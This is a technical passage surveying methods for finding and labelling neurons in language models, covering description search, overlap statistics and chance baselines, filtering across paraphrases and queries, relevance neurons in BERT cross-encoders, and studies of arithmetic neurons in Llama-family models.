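A search also needs descriptions that distinguish one neuron from another. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests this for learned features by giving a language model the evidence about one feature and asking it to pick the correct description from ten. The difficulty depends on the other nine, since "addition" is easy to pick out if they are about cooking and much harder if they include "subtraction", "dates" and "prices".

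Having people check every description would be expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-description pair for a crowdsourced study with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. At that price, checking one description for each of Llama's neurons would cost about a million dollars, nearly 50 times the cost of producing all the descriptions.

### Whether the search finds useful neurons

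Huang and colleagues also ran something close to a description search. For each of the 300 descriptions, they took the neurons in a layer whose descriptions were most similar to it, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons' activations to recognise texts that fit the description. They compared its F1 score with that of a classifier trained on random neurons:

| Number of neurons | Random neurons | Neurons with similar descriptions |
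|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

A neuron chosen by its description does much better than a random one, but the advantage shrinks from 0.31 with one neuron to 0.04 with sixteen. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the most relevant neurons come first. The advantage also shrinks because a classifier can extract a lot of information from random neurons, as Fan and colleagues found in BERT, so the comparison becomes less informative as the number of neurons grows.

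A second experiment tested whether the model uses the neurons. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose some neurons by their descriptions, some by how well their activations matched the concept, and some at random.

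Neurons chosen by activation changed the answer far more often than neurons chosen by description or at random. Those chosen by description did about as well as random neurons, except for numbers, where they did better than random but much worse than neurons chosen by activation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the activation method picked its neurons using the test texts. Descriptions from a newer pipeline might also do better than these, which are from 2023. Even so, it is worth measuring activations before trusting a description when looking for neurons that the model uses for a concept.

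### Where the label problem returns

Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 9 on numbered lists and 6 on sums. The describing model receives only the 10 to 20 strongest excerpts, all of them lists, and writes "numbers in lists". A search for "arithmetic" will rank this neuron below one with a description such as "arithmetic operations and assignments", which Neuronpedia gives for a learned feature in Gemma 3, even though the first neuron may well help the model add. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons that most influence a behaviour are sometimes active at levels too low for their descriptions to cover. The strongest excerpts also depend on which texts the researchers collected.

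Which model writes a description, and by what method, can matter just as much. Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of the same learned feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash described it as "the", while o4-mini, using a different method, described it as responding to Christian doctrinal terms. A search for "Christianity" would find the feature only through o4-mini's description.

Another feature on Neuronpedia has two descriptions: "math problems, equations" and a longer one about the headings, line breaks and opening phrases of step-by-step solutions. A researcher who searched for "arithmetic" and saw only the first would find what looks like a mathematics feature, and would have little reason to consider that it might instead respond to the layout of answers, as the second suggests.

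The wording of descriptions can also be ambiguous. Over 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Neurons with different functions can also share a description. "Numerical values" could apply to a neuron in the first layer that detects a number and to a later one that helps compare two numbers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help count sentences. Because these descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, a search for "capital letters" would probably miss this one even if its role is to signal capitals.

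Researchers can depend less on wording by searching with inputs first and reading the descriptions afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used this as its main strategy for finding learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. A search of the descriptions for "bridge" would easily find the first two but could well miss the third.

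## Comparing the neurons found for different queries

A top-k set for one query mixes neurons for the topic with neurons that rank highly on almost any input. Chen and colleagues found many of the second kind in their search on school subjects. Besides the neurons for option letters and common words mentioned earlier, some recurring neurons promoted punctuation, and one promoted the names of months. Someone who saw only the list for one biology question couldn't tell these neurons from the ones for biology.

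*RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of MLP neurons separately for maths problems, Python tasks and Wikipedia text. If the three lists were random, about one neuron in a million would be on all of them. The reported similarity implies that more than a thousand in a million are on all three, which is roughly 12–22% of each list. A search for either "maths" or "Python" in that model would return all of these shared neurons.

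### Overlap and its chance level

Take two top-k sets, A and B, each with k neurons out of N. Two measures describe how much they have in common:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity is IoU applied to lists of neurons. If the overlap is o, the Jaccard similarity is o / (2 − o), which is lower than the overlap unless the lists are identical or share no neurons.

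Two random lists also share some neurons. Each neuron in A has a probability of k/N of being in B, so the expected number in common is k²/N, and the expected overlap is k/N. For lists of 400 out of 4,096, the sizes in the GPT-J comparison described earlier:

neurons in common = 400² / 4,096 ≈ 39

overlap = 39 / 400 ≈ 9.8%

Jaccard similarity = 39 / (800 − 39) ≈ 0.05

An overlap of 10% is therefore expected by chance for these lists, but it would be a hundred times the chance level for lists of the top 0.1% of neurons.

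*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses an exact test for whether an overlap exceeds chance. The number X of shared members in two random sets follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = x) = C(k, x) C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger one. For lists of 400 neurons out of 4,096, the standard deviation is about 5.6 neurons, so random lists rarely share more than 56. An overlap of 22%, or 88 neurons, is nearly nine standard deviations above chance.

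Two studies illustrate that a small similarity between sets of neurons can be meaningful, and that a large one can mean less than it seems to. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* looked for entries of BERT's hidden states that help identify text from six AI generators, and repeated each search 15 times on different subsets of the data. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) compared the top 2% of neurons for several languages and school subjects in three models.

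| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same AI generator, different subsets | 0.67–0.76 | 0.003–0.005 |
| Different AI generators | about 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Two languages | at most 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Biomedicine and elementary science | 0.012–0.016 | 0.010 |

The lists for different generators have little in common, but they overlap about 24 times as much as random lists. The similarity in the first row is high partly because any two subsets shared about three-quarters or more of their texts, so it doesn't show that new texts would produce the same list.

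The language lists overlap less than random lists would, probably because the scoring reduces the overlap, for instance by favouring neurons that respond to only one language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* attributes the higher overlap between biomedicine and elementary science to their shared biology, but that overlap is only 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level.

### Unrelated queries as a baseline

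The chance level assumes that a search is equally likely to pick any neuron. In practice, some neurons rank highly for every query, so even the lists for unrelated queries usually overlap more than expected by chance. The lists from Wilam's untrained network shared 28% of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance, although that network had learned nothing about Python. A more informative baseline is the overlap between lists for queries that should have little in common.

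In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fell into four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching on pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Chance would give at most 0.1%, so even grammar and physics would seem closely related if compared only with chance. The difference between the two averages is more informative, since tasks in the same domain overlapped more than four times as much as tasks in different domains.

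When Han and colleagues had an algorithm group the tasks only by how much their neurons overlapped, the groups largely matched the four domains. Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, which could produce the same groups. To check this, they ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, and found that only the language tasks separated from the rest. This check isn't conclusive, because GPT-2 also represents meaning less well than the larger models, but a direct control for prompt similarity also suggested that shared vocabulary doesn't explain the groups. Some of the overlap may still come from shared answers, since 16 of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks involve arithmetic, code or algorithms, and many have numbers as answers. The neurons these tasks share could include some that only promote numerals.

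### Keeping what paraphrases share

Comparing lists can also improve them. Rewordings of a query keep its meaning but change accidental features such as word order, so neurons that appear on every list are more likely to be related to the meaning. Dai and colleagues used this idea to refine their lists of neurons for facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland:

1. Write several different prompts for the fact. They had between eight and nine on average.
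2. Score each neuron on each prompt with integrated gradients, and keep those that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass on more than a certain share of the prompts, initially 70%.

With nine prompts, a neuron has to pass on at least seven. If each of BERT's 36,864 neurons had a one-in-ten chance of passing on any prompt by accident, about 3,700 would pass by accident on a single prompt. If these accidental passes were independent, an average of only 0.1 neurons would pass on seven or more of the nine. Real paraphrases often share words and grammar, so the accidental passes are not independent and the filter is weaker than this.

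Dai and colleagues then raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each kind of fact until an average of two to five neurons remained. Their final average of about four neurons per fact therefore reflects this target and doesn't measure how many neurons store a fact.

The filter also can't separate things that all the paraphrases share. Every prompt about Dublin also concerns capitals, so neurons for "capital of" can pass it along with any for Ireland or Dublin. Two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average. Facts of different kinds shared 0.09, about 200 times as many as random sets would share, though Dai and colleagues describe this as almost none.

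The prompts "6+8=" and "six plus eight is" both lead to "14", so a neuron that promotes "14" would pass the filter. If the prompts were sums with different answers, this neuron would fail, and a neuron that helps with all additions would pass. The choice of prompts determines whether the search is for neurons related to "6+8" or to addition in general.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how often the same neurons are found for different examples of a task. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, with 1,000 examples of each task. For every example, they selected the top 10% of neurons by attribution. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example were also selected for at least half of the examples, and almost none were selected for 85% of them. When they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units instead, 88.6% of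 an example's units recurred in at least half of the examples.

The few neurons left after filtering were fairly specific to their task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by about 29 percentage points more than removing the neurons for other tasks did. But filtering over prompts doesn't remove the effect of the scoring rule. When Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching instead of a version of integrated gradients, the two final lists for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.16.

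Two lists can overlap fairly heavily and still not work equally well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for the most important connections between components on several variants of each task. The average Jaccard similarity between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, compared with about 0.03 by chance. In one pair with a similarity of 0.46, the connections found on one variant preserved only 39% of the model's behaviour on the other, whereas that variant's own connections preserved 93%. In the opposite direction, the loss was only 12 percentage points. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

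### Removing what unrelated queries share

Paraphrases of a multiple-choice question all have an option letter as the answer, so any filter that keeps the neurons shared across paraphrases also keeps the neurons for option letters. Removing these neurons requires comparing the question with other questions. Chen and colleagues based their method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA), on this comparison.

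They started with 552 questions from six high-school subjects. For each question, they used three wordings, shuffled the options, and scored neurons with integrated gradients. The neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum formed the question's "cluster". They then multiplied each neuron's attribution by a weight that is lower for neurons that appear in many clusters:

weight = log(|C| / (n + 1))

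|C| is the number of clusters, and n is the number that contain the neuron. Search engines use a similar formula, inverse document frequency, to give less weight to words that occur in most documents. With six clusters, the weights are:

| Clusters that contain the neuron | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | log(6/2) = 1.10 |
| 3 | log(6/4) = 0.41 |
| 5 | log(6/6) = 0 |
| 6 | log(6/7) = −0.15 |

Finally, they took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question and discarded any that appeared in more than 30% of all clusters. This left about 13 per question.

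To test the lists, Chen and colleagues doubled the neurons' activations ("boosting") or set them to zero ("suppressing"). As described earlier, they compared the effect on the questions the neurons came from with the effect on unrelated ones. These are the ratios for Llama-2-7B on school subjects, along with the average changes in the probability of the right answer when the neurons were suppressed:

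| How the neurons were chosen | Ratio, boosted | Ratio, suppressed | Own questions, suppressed | Unrelated questions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | −45% | −45% |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | −86% | −85% |
| QRNCA without the weight | 2.5 | 1.1 | −83% | −74% |
| QRNCA, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | −59% | −34% |
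| Full QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | −28% | −5% |

Both the weight and the removal of common neurons make the lists more specific. But suppressing the listed neurons then has much less effect on the questions they were found for, with the loss falling from 86% to 28%. The model needs many of the discarded neurons to answer a biology question, even though it needs them for every other question too. The full method is better for finding neurons particular to a subject, but the unfiltered one finds more of those that matter to the answer.

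The ratio can also exaggerate differences when the effect on unrelated questions is close to zero. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on questions in six languages, and the full method scored 41.2 for boosting and 36.0 for suppressing. The suppressing score comes from a fall of 56% on questions in the neurons' own language and a rise of 1.6% on questions in the other languages. Random neurons scored 2.0 for boosting because the changes on the two sets of questions were 0.08% and 0.04%.

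### The comparison queries are also a choice of label

The weight depends on which other questions the researcher includes. Imagine an addition neuron in a comparison of six queries, of which only one involves arithmetic. The researcher then adds two more queries:

| Comparison queries | Clusters | Clusters with the neuron | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | 6 | 1 | 1.10 |
| With two poetry queries added | 8 | 1 | 1.39 |
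| With physics and accounting added | 8 | 3 | 0.69 |

Physics and accounting questions often require addition, so they lower the neuron's weight. The model, the arithmetic query and the neuron's attribution are the same in all three cases.

This can change which neuron ranks first. Suppose the addition neuron has an attribution of 0.10 and another neuron, which responds only to the layout of bare sums, has 0.06. The addition neuron leads by 0.139 to 0.083 with the poetry queries, but the layout neuron leads by 0.083 to 0.069 with the physics and accounting queries. Chen and colleagues' 30% rule would then remove the addition neuron, because it appears in three of the eight clusters.

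Something similar could happen with the paper's real questions, which include 100 on maths and 100 on physics. If the comparison covers all 552 questions, a neuron that helped with every maths and physics question would appear in 36% of the clusters, and the method would discard it as common. A neuron that helped with every maths question and nothing else would stay, but its weight would be 1.70, compared with 5.62 for a neuron that appeared for only one question. The method therefore favours neurons for individual questions over neurons for a whole subject.

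The choice of queries also affects what the overlap between lists means. Chen and colleagues found that subjects shared more neurons with each other than languages did, which they take to mean that single neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects. But the subject questions were all in English, while questions in different languages shared almost no words. Neurons for English vocabulary could therefore produce the same pattern, as could the option-letter neurons that Chen and colleagues say their filter missed.

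### Neurons for "relevant" in document search

Many search engines use a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) studied how one such model, MonoBERT, recognises relevant documents. They looked for the neurons behind the labels "relevant" and "non-relevant" in a version trained on web searches from the MS MARCO dataset. They counted every output of a linear layer as a neuron, including outputs in attention blocks.

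They used MS MARCO and seven other datasets, on subjects such as finance, news and Covid-19. For each dataset and label, they ranked neurons with a form of integrated gradients that compares the real text with padding tokens. They then combined the lists in two ways:

- **Intersection** keeps the neurons that rank in the top 1%, say, for every dataset.
- **Fusion** averages each neuron's scores and takes the top 1% of the averages.

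Intersection is strict. A neuron with a 90% chance of making each list has only a 43% chance of making all eight. Fusion is less strict, but a neuron that scores 8 on one dataset and 0 on the other seven has the same average as one that scores 1 on all eight.

Within each dataset, the lists for "relevant" and "non-relevant" had almost no neurons in common. Vast and colleagues suggest that the model uses different signals for the two labels. The setup may explain part of the difference between the lists. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a neuron that always pushes the model towards "relevant" can't also rank highly for "non-relevant".

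To test the lists, they set the neurons to zero and measured the loss in nDCG@10, a score for the quality of the top ten results. They used MS MARCO and LoTTE, a set of five datasets that had played no part in the search. These are the losses for lists based on the top 1%:

| Neurons set to zero | Loss on LoTTE | Loss on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-relevant", from MS MARCO alone | 48% | 52% |
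| "Relevant", from MS MARCO alone | 9% | 9% |
| Both labels, fusion, from MS MARCO alone | 34% | 37% |
| Both labels, fusion over all datasets | 10% | 11% |
| "Non-relevant", intersection of datasets | 9% | 12% |
| "Relevant", intersection of datasets | −0.3% | 4% |
| Random | −0.9% | −0.1% |

Vast and colleagues conclude that the model has a core set of neurons for relevance across subjects. Eight random lists of the top 1% would almost never have a neuron in common, so the intersection isn't due to chance. But removing the shared "relevant" neurons had no statistically significant effect, nor did removing the longer "relevant" list from MS MARCO. The intersections contain fewer neurons than the other lists, which could partly explain why removing them had less effect. Removing the "non-relevant" neurons from a single dataset had the largest effect, and did nearly as much damage on the new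 subjects in LoTTE.

Vast and colleagues also propose that MonoBERT has separate neurons for subjects outside its training data. Part of their evidence is that the intersection of the seven datasets other than MS MARCO is larger than the intersection of all eight. This would be true whatever the model did, because adding a dataset to an intersection can never make it larger. Comparing pairs of datasets is more informative. Two of the other datasets shared more neurons with each other than either shared with MS MARCO, but this pattern was clear only after Vast and colleagues left out two of the seven.

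The same team later extended the work to three cross-encoders, two sizes of MonoBERT and the smaller MiniLM, in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026). This time they looked only at attention heads and the hidden units of MLP blocks. They also changed the label. Each test now included a query, a relevant passage and a non-relevant one, and a neuron scored highly if it increased the gap between the model's scores for the two passages. "Relevant" therefore meant "more relevant than this other passage", and a neuron that raised both scores equally would no longer rank highly.

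On six datasets outside the training data, intersection and fusion gave similar numbers of neurons for MiniLM, but the intersection was nearly empty for both sizes of MonoBERT. Fusion always returns 1% of the neurons, so someone who used it alone would have found "relevance neurons" in all three models and missed this difference. Vast and colleagues infer that MiniLM has a more consistent way of judging relevance. They also suggest that MonoBERT may have more parameters than it needs and so may have learned several ways to do the same job. In that case, different neurons could make the top 1% on different datasets, and a strict intersection would miss most of them.

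The new study again points to neurons specific to unfamiliar subjects, using the same comparison of intersections with and without the training data, but it didn't test these lists by removing the neurons. It also found that a high score doesn't guarantee a role in judging relevance. In MonoBERT, the method gave high scores to attention directed at the tokens that separate the query from the passage, but further analysis suggested that these tokens carry no information about relevance.

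## What searches for arithmetic neurons have found

Four studies have searched for arithmetic neurons, mostly in models with six to eight billion parameters. All four scored units by their effect on the model's answer, but they found quite different kinds of units. Some respond to numbers in a certain range, others respond to a remainder or a digit, and others promote one answer, such as "eight". The studies differ in the problems they gave the model, what they compared those problems with, and which parts of the model they searched.

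### Problems in digits and in words

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* began with whole MLP blocks in GPT-J. The researchers replaced each block's output with its output on a question with different numbers, then measured the effect on the answer. The blocks in the second half of the model, at the last token, accounted for 40% of the total effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale. This share fell to 4% when the two questions had the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late blocks therefore seem to carry information about the answer more than about the numbers in the question.

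The researchers then ranked the output entries of layer 19, the late block with the largest effect. These entries are not hidden units. The top 400 for problems in digits and the top 400 for problems in words shared 50% of their members, about five times the share expected by chance. The overlaps with number retrieval (22–23%) and factual questions (9–10%), described earlier, were much smaller.

An overlap of 50% suggests that the two notations share part of a mechanism, but half of the list changes when only the notation does. Some of that change may have little to do with calculation. The answer to a problem written in words is "fourteen", so an entry that promotes only the token "14" can't help produce it. The overlap also counts all 400 entries equally, although a few of them may have most of the effect.

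### Ranges, remainders and digits

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched the hidden units instead and asked what each one responds to. They gave four models bare problems such as "226−68=" and patched each neuron at the last token with its activation from another, randomly chosen problem. If r is the correct answer and r′ is the answer to the other problem, the neuron's score is

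E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability afterwards. Suppose patching a neuron lowers the correct answer from 90% to 45% and raises the other answer from 0.1% to 1%. The score is ½ (9 + 1) = 5, and 4.5 of this comes from an answer that the model still considers very unlikely. When Nikankin and colleagues scored whole blocks and attention heads by logits instead, the same components came out on top, so this quirk may not matter much in practice.

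In Llama3-8B, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, which makes 3,200 for each of the four operations. This is about 1.4% of the neurons in those layers, but the model could still produce correct answers when they set the rest to their averages. They then plotted each neuron's activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. Many plots showed clear patterns, which they sorted into five types:

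| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number falls within an interval | Differences between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers in the problem are the same | Subtractions with the answer 0 |
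| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Divisions with the answer 4, 5 or 7 |

To assign these types automatically, they tested each neuron against many specific patterns:

1. Choose a pattern, such as "the answer is divisible by 8", and list the k problems that fit it.
2. Record the neuron's activation on every problem. If the pattern is one that should promote answers directly, multiply each activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights favour the correct answer.
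3. List the k problems with the highest values.
4. If the two lists have at least 60% of their problems in common, assign the pattern to the neuron.

A neuron can match several patterns, and 91% of the top neurons for each operation matched at least one.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by inspecting matches, as a compromise between false matches and missed ones. The threshold is much stricter for some patterns than for others. About half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron that responded at random would match "the first number is even" at 50%, and one with a slight preference for even numbers would pass. The random neuron would match "the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 15" at only about 7%. Each neuron also has many chances to match something, since there are about 250 remainder patterns alone. Running the same procedure on randomly chosen neurons would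 show how much of the 91% to expect from any set of neurons.

The ablations are stronger evidence that the patterns matter. Zeroing all the neurons assigned to one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on problems that didn't fit it. In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues used only the numbers in a problem and its answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Zeroing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons assigned to patterns that the problem didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

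Both sets of neurons in the second test came from the list for arithmetic, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference. A neuron can therefore be essential to "226−68=" and nearly irrelevant to another subtraction.

### Neurons for one answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, looked for neurons by comparing a model with a copy in which an attention head had been zeroed. They zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B in turn and tested the model on two-digit problems. Zeroing most heads made little difference, but zeroing head 22 in layer 17 lowered accuracy from 97% to 43% on addition and from 94% to 72% on subtraction. Division depended more on head 19 in layer 14, and zeroing it lowered accuracy from 51% to 14%.

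They then scored every neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the answer, as in their earlier work on facts. They did this once in the intact model and once without head 22, and ranked the neurons by how much their scores fell. These are the three neurons they highlight for "3+5=":

| Neuron | Some of the tokens it promotes | Score | Score without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3696 in layer 28 | "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit", "acht" | 0.82 | 0.13 |
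| 7164 in layer 25 | "six", "eight", "acht", "twelve" | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 5769 in layer 19 | "eight", "VIII", "8", "III", "huit" | 0.20 | 0.06 |

All three neurons promote "eight", and none of their top tokens is about adding. Rai and Yao's search for addition neurons would probably have discarded them because it required tokens such as "add" and "plus".

To test the method more widely, Yu and Ananiadou made a separate list for every one-digit addition and subtraction. They zeroed either the neurons on the list or all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31:

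| Neurons on the list | Accuracy lost without them | Accuracy lost without the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |

For a given problem, 99 of the roughly 165,000 neurons in these layers are nearly enough to produce the answer. The result was weaker in other cases. For one-digit division, removing the top 99 lowered accuracy by 84.6%, but removing the others also lowered it by 48.7%. For two-digit subtraction in GPT-J, the drops were 58.4% and 37.5%.

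Each problem has its own list, so the model has more than 99 arithmetic neurons. These neurons may not be specific to arithmetic. A question about how many legs a spider has might use the same "eight" neurons, but the test includes no such questions. Llama-7B also writes numbers one digit at a time, so a neuron that promotes "8" could help with 18 or 80 too, which one-digit problems can't test.

### The same problem in symbols, code and stories

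Naganna and colleagues asked whether the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for bare arithmetic problems also work on Python code and word problems. They studied three Llama-3 models and ran a separate search for each format and operation. They used attribution patching to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidate neurons, then reranked these using activation patching with the score E and kept 200.

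For the first stage, they ranked neurons by average score plus one standard deviation. This was meant to favour large and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation favours inconsistent ones. That may be useful here, because a neuron that matters only when the answer is divisible by 8 will have an inconsistent effect.

The Jaccard similarity of the three formats' lists was highest at about 50–100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew. Random lists would become steadily more similar as they grew, so the formats share their most important neurons more than the rest. Naganna and colleagues counted 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B.

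To test whether the shared neurons were sufficient, they set all the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to their average values. The model added and subtracted nearly as well as normal when the shared set came from lists of about 100–500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed longer lists. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

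They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. It corrected 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, about 90% of transfers from word problems to symbols succeeded, but transfers from code were less reliable. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

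Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit for both formats, and that failures come mostly from the state of the circuit's neurons. The transfers show that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in either format. They are weaker evidence about why the model failed, because both runs involve the same numbers and the copied activations may already contain the answer. If the model misread a word problem in layer 5, inserting "14" in layer 20 would still correct the answer. Neurons like Yu and Ananiadou's "eight" neurons might be enough for this, even if the model used different neurons to work out the sum in each format.

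Nor do the shared neurons always respond to the same thing. Naganna and colleagues classified them separately in each format with Nikankin and colleagues' procedure and 60% threshold. They then counted how many neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats. For comparison, they shuffled the types among the neurons:

| Operation in Llama-3-8B | Exact agreement | Agreement after shuffling |
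|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

On average, 30.6% of neurons have the same set of types in every format. This measure is strict, since a neuron with three types in one format and only two of them in another counts as a mismatch. A more lenient measure, the average Jaccard similarity between a neuron's types in two formats, was 0.70 for addition, compared with 0.32 after shuffling. For multiplication it was 0.76, but the shuffled value was also higher, at 0.57.

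Even exact agreement is also a lenient test, because the comparison treats all patterns in the answer's remainder as one category. A neuron that responds to answers that are multiples of 8 when problems are written in symbols, and to multiples of 5 when they are written in code, would count as consistent. The same neurons clearly contribute in all three formats, and their roles are more similar than chance would predict, but the evidence that each neuron has the same role in all three is modest.

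### What the searches leave out

Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both chose neurons using only problems that the model solved. This excludes few problems when the model is accurate, but Llama-3.2-1B solved only 528 of the 2,520 multiplications written in symbols (21%), so a list of its multiplication neurons chosen this way reflects only those problems. It solved 73% of the multiplications written in code, so the neurons for the two formats are also chosen using different sets of problems.

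Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones. The failed problems fit the patterns of more neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. A failed problem may therefore involve the usual neurons at the wrong strength, which a search limited to correct answers can't reveal.

Both searches also start at layer 16 in the 8B models, near where a simple classifier can first read the answer from the model's internal state. Starting there favours neurons that help write the answer over neurons that prepare the numbers. Naganna and colleagues assigned more than three times as many labels about the answer as about the numbers being added to the shared addition neurons. The choice of layers probably explains part of this difference.

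Neurons in earlier layers also contribute to arithmetic. In the first layer of Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to numbers above 100 and another that responds to numbers ending in 8. About 1% of that layer's neurons were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou found neurons in the first 16 layers of Llama-7B that promote no recognisable number words until an attention layer transforms their output. One promotes "rd", "quarters" and "Constraint" before the transformation, and "three", "triple" and "III" after it. Zeroing 1,953 such neurons lowered accuracy on one-digit problems by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for random neurons from the same layers.

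The neurons that process the numbers are mostly active at the number tokens, so a search limited to the last token would miss them even if it covered every layer. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers at earlier tokens and others may add them at the last token, and their search can't connect the two groups.

The problems also cover a narrow range. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues excluded negative answers and any answer too long for a single token. For division, they kept only the whole-number part of the answer, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11, and dividing a smaller number by a larger one always gives 0. About half of Nikankin and colleagues' division problems have the answer 0, so a neuron that simply promotes "0" could rank highly as a division neuron.

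### One group or many narrow detectors

If "arithmetic" named a single group of neurons, the lists for different operations should be nearly the same. Nikankin and colleagues found an average IoU of 54% between the lists for two operations. For lists of equal size, this means that about 70% of the neurons on one list are also on the other, compared with about 1.4% expected by chance. By this measure, the four operations share most of their important neurons, though Nikankin and colleagues consider the overlap low and treat each operation as a separate circuit.

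A search of the same model with a different score found much less sharing. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons responsible for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. They used three-digit problems that need no carrying, such as 347 + 231. For each digit position, they ranked neurons by the Fisher score, which measures how well a neuron's activation separates problems with different digits in that position. Addition and subtraction shared only 9–20% of their top 100 neurons per layer, which is far below 70% but still far above the 0.7% expected by chance.

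The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all pairs of operations and used longer lists. The scores also measure different things. A neuron that promotes "578" has a similar effect on 347 + 231 and on 809 − 231, so patching may put it on the lists for both operations. The Fisher score is high for neurons that distinguish 7 + 1 from other pairs of digits, and those pairs may not produce the same activations in subtraction.

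The number of neurons found varies even more than the overlap. Baeumel and colleagues' groups for addition together included about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B on average. That is more than 8,000 neurons per layer, compared with the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

Still, the digit groups do affect the digits they are meant to control. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into the run for 347 + 231 = 578, and the model answered 573. For addition in Llama 3 8B, such transfers changed the intended digit and no others in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. These figures use the best cut-off for each group, so they are probably somewhat too high.

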